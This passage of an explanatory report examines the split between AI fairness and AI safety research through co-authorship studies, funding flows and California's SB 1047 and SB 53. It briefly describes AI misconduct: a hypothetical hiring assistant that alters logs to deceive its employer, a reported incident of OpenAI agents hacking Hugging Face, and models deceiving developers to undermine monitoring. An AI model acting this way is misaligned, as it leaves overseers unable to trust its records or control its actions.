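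The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring the communities together. According to CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate, the association grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023. A steering committee under Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a registered non-profit that November. It held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit there.

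*The path to safe, ethical AI*, from SRI, a University of Toronto institute, names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who have all warned about extinction, among those present. But Hinton sits on the institute's advisory board, and a list of famous guests is a poor guide to who else attended. The second conference, in February 2026, was larger, with more than 800 researchers from 65 countries according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

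The papers from IASEAI's conference came out in July 2026. A search of the proceedings returns 58 items, including Roytburg and Miller's study of the split, one on privacy in language models, and one on which chores people would like robots to do. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, announced a $1.95 million grant for the association in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026).

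Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI but point out that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. People can attend the same conference for years without working together. A better sign of success would be an increase in papers written jointly by people from both sides who had previously published only on their own side.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, posted the first large study of such collaboration in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used surveys of each field to compile 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They searched the papers for these keywords, then used a language model to remove those that were not mainly about either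 field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms among four matches scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. They scored authors in the same way, from all their papers together. They left out people with only one paper and drew a network of the remaining 4,564, linking any two who had written a paper together.

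They found that 83.1% of the network's links joined people from the same community, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. Roytburg and Miller do not give the numbers of links behind the percentages, but it is possible to reconstruct their proportions. Suppose there are 73.5 links between safety researchers, 56.8 between ethics researchers and 26.5 that cross between the communities. Then:

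- safety: 73.5 / (73.5 + 26.5) = 73.5%
- ethics: 56.8 / (56.8 + 26.5) = 68.2%
- overall: (73.5 + 56.8) / (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5) = 83.1%

The safety and ethics percentages alone determine these proportions, which then give the correct overall percentage. The overall percentage is higher because each link between the two communities lowers both separate percentages but is counted only once in the overall one.

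The reconstruction can also be used to estimate how many links would cross between the communities by chance. Each link has two ends. Safety researchers hold 2 × 73.5 + 26.5 = 173.5 of these ends (55.3%), and ethics researchers hold 2 × 56.8 + 26.5 = 140.1 (44.7%). If the ends paired up at random, 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51%, of links would fall within a community and about 49% would cross. In the real network, only about 17% cross.

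### The authors in the middle

The homophily figure is harder to interpret because 51% of the people in the network are mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations occur between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this cannot be right under their own definitions. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both their scores, so at least one of them would no longer be pure. A network of pure authors therefore could not have any links between the two fields, and its homophily would be 100%.

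At least one person in every crossing link must therefore be a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller placed on one side, perhaps according to which keyword list that person matched more often, though they do not explain the rule. The way the three percentages fit together also suggests that the calculation used only two groups. If so, some crossing links may join two people who both work on both subjects.

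The method also raises measured homophily, because a shared safety paper counts towards both co-authors' labels and makes those labels more likely to match. For example, two co-authors might each have three papers, one a safety paper they wrote together and two others whose subjects are decided by separate coin tosses. Each is labelled as an ethics author only if both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. The chance that both get the same label is therefore (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 62.5%, even though neither has any preference about whom to work with.

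The 51% baseline is therefore probably too low. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, which breaks the connection between a shared paper and a shared label, so the test doesn't correct for this effect. One remedy would be to label each author using only papers written without the co-author in question. Homophily would probably still be above chance, since 83.1% is well above the 62.5% in this simple example, but by less.

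The labels may also be inaccurate. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who validates a bias audit can pick up a safety match. The keyword search performed poorly by itself, with false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics in a trial on hand-labelled papers. The language model then removed irrelevant papers quite reliably, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 91% and 94% of them. But the model was used only to filter papers, and the safety and ethics labels still came from the keywords.

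Silva and Oduro reclassified 4,317 of the same papers using their own definitions. They agreed that 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers were about ethics, but counted only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety research. Most of the other safety papers were about the reliability of ordinary systems or general machine learning. Neither definition is wrong, and Roytburg and Miller's resembles the broad notion of safety in *Concrete Problems*. But because their definition is broad, their 83.1% figure mostly reflects the distance between fairness researchers and technical researchers of several kinds, and much less the distance between people who study bias and people who fear extinction.

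### Short paths and busy bridges

Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. The table shows the share of author pairs within reach of each other.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
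| 7 or fewer | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the mixed pairs, those with one author from each community, 16.9% are within five steps of each other. With shuffled labels the figure would be 21.5%, so this is evidence of separation. But mixed pairs are more likely to be within five steps than pairs of fairness researchers, who are rather scattered. Safety researchers form a denser group that is easier to reach from anywhere. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-community pairs is no longer statistically significant.

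The connection between the communities seems to depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile for this reason.

Roytburg and Miller's own comparison undercuts much of this. When they shuffled the labels, the same 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so only about five of the 58 percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics. The figure for the top 5% of authors was 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. In any network that contains a few people with hundreds of co-authors, most paths will run through those people, whatever the two groups are. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share that passed through the top 1% fell to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

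Work inside the safety field also depends on a few people who connect the others. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students in the social sciences, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest paths between other people. Many had moved between universities and companies mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities, which suggests that they work mostly among themselves.

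The two students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and forums, and a reader suggested that fellowship programmes, which borrow their mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are. Despite these limitations, the map is useful because it describes AI safety as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and money but stay independent. If safety research is itself divided between these institutions, some of the distance between fairness researchers and safety researchers may be distance between universities and companies.

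### Four ways to treat another field

Researchers can ignore, criticise or learn from each other's work without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. They compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with their 1,780 safety papers. They had GPT-6 Luna, a language model, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales.

The first scale, engagement, measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. The second, integration, measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four combinations:

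| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

A paper arguing that fear of runaway machines hides the failures of today's hiring software would count as confrontation. A paper would count as bridging if it discussed the two fields' different standards of evidence and then designed one inspection to catch both biased shortlists and altered logs. Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged, and the remaining 163 fell into the other three modes.

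The names of the modes are more dramatic than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on recognising blurred road signs gets the same label if its author simply had no reason to mention fairness. The model's instructions were also strict, so a fairness paper that used safety researchers' training methods got no credit for engagement unless it discussed their views. The name "compartmentalised coexistence" is even stranger, because a paper has to connect the two fields' concerns to score high on integration. The 95.4% figure mainly shows that few researchers write about the relationship between the fields, which is probably true of most neighbouring fields.

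It is also unclear how reliable the scores are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores when they found the explanations persuasive. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because its explanations had influenced the people checking it.

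The 272 papers included every paper the model had first classified in a rare mode, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it had classified as disengaged. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could plausibly have misclassified as many as 3% of the rest. That is about 100 papers, which is large compared with 163.

The two collections also differ in ways that affect the comparison. The ethics papers come only from FAccT and AIES, but by Silva and Oduro's count, most fairness research appears at machine-learning conferences. The safety papers include general work from large laboratories, such as a paper on generating images faster. Researchers writing such papers have little reason to discuss another field's view of risk.

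### Where the fields meet

Despite these problems, one difference is large. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* as an example. This fits the public record, in which fairness researchers have often attacked existential safety research by name. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers confronted the other field, and most fairness researchers have never published such an attack at FAccT or AIES.

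Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or social media, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, so their figures also don't show that existential safety researchers are more polite. The figures would leave out the reader on the effective altruism forum who dismissed Gebru's essay as a bad-faith attack, but would include a fairness researcher who made a similar attack at FAccT.

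The fields engage with each other mainly on value alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the remedies they discuss, and two categories stood out. Moral reasoning, which covers people's preferences and conflicts between their values, appeared in 9.87% of disengaged papers but in about 31% of both bridging and confrontation papers. Training models on human preferences appeared in 10.14% of disengaged papers, 25.42% of bridging papers and 37.50% of confrontation papers.

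Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example by using training on human feedback to investigate whose values a model should follow. Confrontation papers dispute that step, and ask whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. The fields therefore both cooperate and fight most over the word "alignment". One would expect this if the word is an empty signifier, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, or a boundary object. It also fits Abbott's theory, since both communities claim the same problem.

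The fields hardly engage with each other on technical reliability. About a fifth of disengaged papers discuss making models robust, for instance against deliberate attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers do.

Papers from the rare modes seldom reject outright the particular dangers and remedies they discuss. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 positions in these papers and classified 70.89% as endorsements, 26.32% as conditional or mixed, and 1.36%, about 17 positions, as rejections. Nobody checked these classifications independently. If they are roughly right, the dispute in academic papers is milder than the one in newspapers, and is more about conditions and priorities than about whether a danger exists.

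Researchers in both fields also share some doubts about how people test AI. One ethics paper in the study argues that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a statement may only be detecting words like "not".

The fields show signs of growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety and ethics papers had grown more similar, mainly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers more. This could reflect a real exchange of ideas, or safety researchers' growing interest in chatbots that millions of people use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more alike.

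### Who cites whom

No one appears to have published a direct count of citations between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller considered citations too noisy and preferred co-authorship as a sign of active collaboration. *What holds AI safety together?*, written by students, also considered counting citations but found no fair way to do so, because older papers have had more time to collect them, much of the field's work consists of posts and preprints, and it is often unclear whether a citation is friendly.

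The closest substitute is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. Safety researchers therefore seem to mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety, despite complaints that safety researchers ignore ethics. But a passing mention counts as much as a detailed discussion in these figures. Publication dates also matter, because an author writing for FAccT in 2018 had far less safety research to refer to than one writing in 2025.

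A proper citation study could allow for the relative sizes of the two fields. Suppose that fairness papers from one year contain 1,000 references to earlier work in the two fields, and that safety papers make up 40% of that earlier work. If fairness researchers had no preference, about 400 of the references would be to safety papers. If the actual number were 100, they would be citing safety research at a quarter of the expected rate. Safety papers might cite fairness research at half the expected rate, or a tenth. Co-authorship can't reveal such a difference between the fields, because it is always mutual.

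Someone would still have to read a sample of the citations, because a citation need not mean agreement, as the pause letter's use of "Stochastic Parrots" showed. A safety researcher may cite *Gender Shades* only as a standard example, and a fairness researcher may cite InstructGPT only for its useful training method. Readers could sort the citations into agreement, criticism, borrowed methods and courtesy. They would also need a comparison, such as how often researchers in computer vision and language processing cite each other, to judge whether the gap between safety and ethics is unusual.

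A citation study could start with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which about 5,000 papers cite, according to an estimate by one of the students' readers. If fairness researchers wrote many of those papers, the two communities read each other more than their joint papers suggest. The study could also look for safety papers that fail to credit earlier fairness research on the same problem, and for fairness papers that fail to credit earlier safety research. A pattern of such omissions would be much stronger evidence for Abbott's theory than a shortage of joint papers.

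## Who paid for each field

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, has run a programme worth about $20 million in each field, both with private partners. For the fairness programme, NSF and Amazon each planned to give about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), and they made their first awards in 2020. NSF announced the safety programme in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Its partners were Open Philanthropy, which contributed $5 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

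Judging by these programmes alone, the two fields had equal support. Private money has been much less even.

### Grants for existential safety

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

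The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists ten funders besides Coefficient Giving. Together, the eleven gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. Many of these figures are guesses. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because some of the funders give to each other.

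Estimates for the same funder and year can differ widely. *Closing the Gap*, a blog essay by bradleclerc on the split between the two fields, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2024 at $50 million to $63 million. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gives a figure about three times as high, which includes security and recruitment, and possibly grants that do not appear in public lists.

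The word "safety" also covers different things in different budgets. The bulletin's safety total includes $250 million expected in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so some of that money may pay for work on present harms.

The number of jobs has grown too. By one estimate, the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. Governments have also provided money. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute.

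### Grants for fairness

Fairness researchers have had no single funder of this size. Universities, government agencies and foundations each paid for part of the work. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, started with $3.7 million, according to bradleclerc. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI.

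MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five funding areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. "Security" includes automated decisions about credit and lending, as well as driverless cars. Fairness researchers have studied such decisions for years, so these foundations also use a broad idea of safety, though they call it "security".

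Most of the $500 million does not go through a common fund. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* explains that the foundations make grants both separately and together, and some of the separate grants might have happened without the initiative. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first grants from the common fund, in May 2026. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which researches policy on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, each got $500,000. So did the Council on Foreign Relations and the Pulitzer Center, which will use the money to train journalists. Another $3 million went to a project to bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The first grants came to $8 million in total, and the fund set aside $10 million more for an open call.

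The $500 million is pledged over five years, but Bradleclerc compares all of it with one year of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, describing it as about four times as large. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 and about a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient Giving's yearly totals need a similar correction because some of its grants last several years. For example, the $68 million it recommended for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will last three years.

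| Money | Period | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon | Three years from 2020 | About $20 million | Computing research on fairness, with half from Amazon | Nextgov |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments for technical safety, security and building the field | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, expected by the end of the year | Coefficient Giving |
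| Safety funders together | 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected grants, many of them guesses, with some double counting | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | A pledge by ten foundations, covering five subjects | MacArthur Foundation |
| Humanity AI's common fund | 2026 | $18 million | $8 million in grants and $10 million for an open call | Ford Foundation |

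Public records can understate these totals. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the award budgets it lists leave out Amazon's contribution, so adding them up gives only about half the program's funding.

A larger problem is that fairness work is spread over several professions. A civil rights lawyer may spend a third of her time on hiring software, and a sociologist may study it as part of a project on low-paid work. A count of fairness researchers or their grants could miss either of them. Existential safety is easier to count because many of its researchers work at organisations founded for that purpose.

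Company spending is even harder to classify. InstructGPT was both an alignment project and a better product, so its cost could reasonably count as either alignment research or product development. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, will continue inside the company. Without internal accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of that work the company would have paid for anyway to improve its products.

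In philanthropy, the gap between the two fields is still too large for these problems to explain. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is twenty times as large as the first round of grants from Humanity AI's common fund. The figures for government and company money are too poor to tell which field gets more.

### Did funders make the boundary?

Bradleclerc argues that money explains much of the divide that Roytburg and Miller measured, because each community's criticism of the other also helps it appeal to its own funders. In this account, a fairness researcher who calls extinction a distraction gives a progressive foundation a reason to fund fairness research, and a safety researcher who calls ethics vague gives a technical funder a reason to fund safety research. The researchers can all be sincere, since funders can choose people who already hold the views they like.

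The wording of grant calls is partial evidence of how funders separated the two fields. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* offers researchers $80,000 a year for work that meets the institute's definition of existential safety research. Research on preventing racial discrimination by programs that predict reoffending does not qualify by itself. The institute calls such work valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship".

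The institute states this boundary explicitly, but the same sentence also excludes work on preventing driverless cars from crashing. The institute is therefore separating existential risk from all smaller risks rather than singling out fairness. It has also paid for work outside this boundary, such as the conference association that tries to bring the two communities together.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, none of which is discrimination. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them". That describes the hiring assistant that alters its logs, but not the screener that copies its employer's past choices, because the employer gave it that goal. Open Philanthropy also told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two main scenarios,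 in which AI reaches or far exceeds human ability.

The funder admitted that the 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Funders may strengthen a boundary this way without meaning to. Evaluators who trained in one community will understand its proposals best, and the researchers they fund will train the next evaluators. A fairness researcher could be at a disadvantage even if every evaluator thought fairness mattered.

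The funder's earlier description of the subject was broader. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* suggested paying for research in law, ethics and economics as well as technical work. It mentioned AI as a tool for social control alongside AI with values opposed to humanity's interests. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, was limited to alignment in deep learning systems. A later call, summarised in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, again included law and policy, but only for reducing catastrophic risks, which was a more definite limit on the harms that counted than GiveWell's document had set.

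Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) limits its $10 million to education, labour, and the arts and humanities, and excludes projects that are mainly research and do not advance "community leadership and action". Laboratory research on deceptive models would not qualify. *Gender Shades* would probably not have qualified either, since it audited commercial software without organising the people the software misclassified. The call favours fairness activists over fairness researchers, so it fits poorly with the boundary Roytburg and Miller measured between two groups of researchers.

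NSF's fairness and safety programmes both covered transparency. Columbia University's *NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021) lists it among the fairness topics, along with explainability and social bias. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an Alignment Forum post, lists it for the safety programme and includes research on the internal logic of models. The same post quotes a rule against proposals that increase safety mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy. The rule seems meant to exclude ordinary work on better models. It could also have counted against a proposal to make face-analysis software more accurate for darker-skinned women, but it does not exclude fairness as a subject.

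This overlap weakens bradleclerc's best example, a researcher who wants to look inside a language model to find out how it represents race. Bradleclerc thinks fairness funders would find the project too technical and safety funders would find it too concerned with justice, but does not identify anyone whose application failed for either reason. NSF's fairness programme covered both halves of the project while it ran, and Open Philanthropy's 21 areas include finding out which features a model represents. The researcher might still have had trouble in 2026, because the fairness programme had ended and a safety funder might have prioritised work on deception over work on race.

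The two communities disagreed before most of their funding arrived. Both existed by 2014, while the largest grants to either date from 2025 and 2026. Funders therefore did not create the boundary, but they have probably made it harder to cross. A young researcher who needs a salary has good reason to describe a project in one funder's terms.

Coefficient Giving also funds work on who gains and who loses from AI, but classifies it as global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the funder's call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, with $10 million to $30 million available. That is at most 3% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but more than Humanity AI's open call might offer.

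### Money from the industry

Fairness researchers have taken money from companies whose products they might have to criticise. Amazon sold face-recognition software while paying for half of NSF's fairness programme. Nextgov reported that Amazon had no role in selecting the grants, which rules out the most direct form of influence. But Amazon helped steer the programme, whose stated aim was AI systems that people would "readily" accept and use. A researcher could pursue that aim by making hiring software fairer, but one who suspected that employers should not use such software at all would have found it awkward to apply.

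Two studies by fairness researchers raised concerns about industry influence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities who had written on AI ethics and whose funding was known, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft warned about industry's influence on FAccT, drawing on experience in medicine, where companies pay for studies of their own products. Neither study shows that a company changed a particular result.

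People on company ethics teams are the most at risk of losing their funding, because their employer can close the team. Twitter laid off most of its algorithmic ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in March 2023. Safety teams are no more secure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and it disbanded the team in May 2024.

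Existential safety research now has much larger financial ties to the industry, through the value of AI companies' shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation.

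Anthropic will put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' donations. In total, about a fifth of its shares will go to public-benefit purposes, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the initial price. If 1% of that went to existential safety, it would pay for more than a year and a half of grants at the 2026 rate. No one knows whether it will, since the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on workers as one use for its fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

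Some existential safety researchers want governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI. If they succeeded, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value, and so would the pledges. A safety organisation that hopes for this money therefore has a financial reason to prefer milder rules, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to.

The fund gives donors considerable control. Anthropic is setting it up as a wholly owned company. AFP notes that an ordinary foundation must pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns, while Anthropic's fund will decide how much to disclose. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

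Some existential safety funders take the danger seriously. The Future of Life Institute makes its fellows promise to give half their pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years, even on a safety team. It considers such a move "a net negative for humanity". Coefficient Giving has encouraged people at the leading AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects. It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That investigation is evidence of independence from OpenAI, but a similar investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test because Coefficient Giving's founders invested in Anthropic.

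Fairness organisations also benefit from technology fortunes, though mostly older ones. Humanity AI's foundations include the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from eBay, and the Packard Foundation, whose money comes from Hewlett-Packard. These fortunes depend much less on the price of one AI company. Newer money has begun to reach similar groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, including community arts groups and local news organisations, after a first fund of the same size in 2025. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients do not have to use OpenAI's products. Humanity AI is offering a fifth as much through an open call, which invites some of the same groups to challenge AI that does not serve their communities.

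## Government definitions of AI safety

When legislators define safety, they decide what companies have to test for and therefore which experts companies have to hire, whereas a foundation's definition matters mainly to people who want its money. Abbott counted the law among the places where professions compete for work, and since 2022 both fairness researchers and existential safety researchers have had a stake in that competition.

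### The Blueprint and SB 1047

In October 2022, the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as nonbinding guidance. The blueprint listed five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human who can fix mistakes. It covered any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services.

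The White House's definition of algorithmic discrimination clearly covers the hiring screener that copied its employer's past choices. It includes unjustified "impacts" as well as unjustified treatment, so it would not matter whether the employer had meant to favour one group. Developers were supposed to consult affected communities, test for disparities before and after release, publish the results where possible, and consider not releasing the system at all. Fairness researchers had been doing or recommending most of this for years. The assistant that altered its logs would also fail to meet the White House's expectations, which included continuous monitoring and valid explanations.

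California's legislators defined harm very differently two years later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, along with some models that developers made by adapting them. Developers had to take care to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
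- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Suppose biased hiring software built on one of these models cost 20,000 people $25,000 each in lost pay. The total of $500 million would match the bill's figure for damage, but it would almost certainly not be a critical harm, because job discrimination is not a cyberattack, is seldom a crime, and is hard to describe as a threat to public security. The bill excluded discrimination because of the type of harm, regardless of its size.

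The assistant that altered the hiring system's logs was more likely to attract official attention. Developers had to report a "safety incident" to the state's attorney general if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included cases where a model acted without a user's request. Altering the logs does little damage by itself, but someone might have argued that it was a warning sign.

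Wang (2024) concludes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the two documents define safety in fundamentally different ways. A model could be safe under SB 1047 and fail the Blueprint, or follow the Blueprint and cause a critical harm. The first claim is plainly right. The second is less certain, because the White House also objected to systems with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of endangering a community. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit that description, although White House officials were evidently thinking about other dangers.

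### From the veto to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly for reasons that resembled those of fairness researchers. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He contrasted it with bills he had signed on current risks, which he said followed principles of "accountability, fairness, and transparency", the three words behind FAccT's name. He also worried that the bill could hold back innovation and that small models might be as dangerous as large ones.

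He then asked a group of experts for a report, and a year later signed a replacement, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, describes a "catastrophic risk" as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The table compares the three texts.

| | Blueprint (2022) | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
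|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Vetoed | Law |
| Systems covered | Any that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to services | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations for over $100 million, and some adapted versions | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Weapons | Not named | Making or using one, with mass casualties | Expert-level help in making or releasing one |
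| Models acting without oversight | People can ask for a human instead, where appropriate | Acts that would be crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Escape from human control | Not named | Not a separate category | A separate category |
| Other grave harms | Covered if they affect rights, opportunities or access | Covered if comparably severe | Not covered |
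| Discrimination | One of the five protections | Not named | Not named |

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in most respects. It drops the category of other grave harms, which had given campaigners some room to argue that a social harm was severe enough to count. But it is the first of the three to name a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Even the assistant falls outside this requirement, because it deceived its employer, which is a user and not the developer, and nobody was at risk of dying.

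Newsom's main complaint about high-risk uses applies equally to SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and companies by revenue. The largest change was in what companies have to do. SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow their own plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) puts the highest fine at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first offence could have reached a tenth of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. This suggests the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than the choice of harms, although the experts' report may also have changed his mind.

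SB 53 covered loss of control but not bias, although the committee staff's analysis of the bill discussed both. The staff followed the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, in listing both as malfunctions, and attributed them to "misalignment" between what a model does and what it is for. They added that bias had already had real effects, while experts still disputed how serious loss of control might be.

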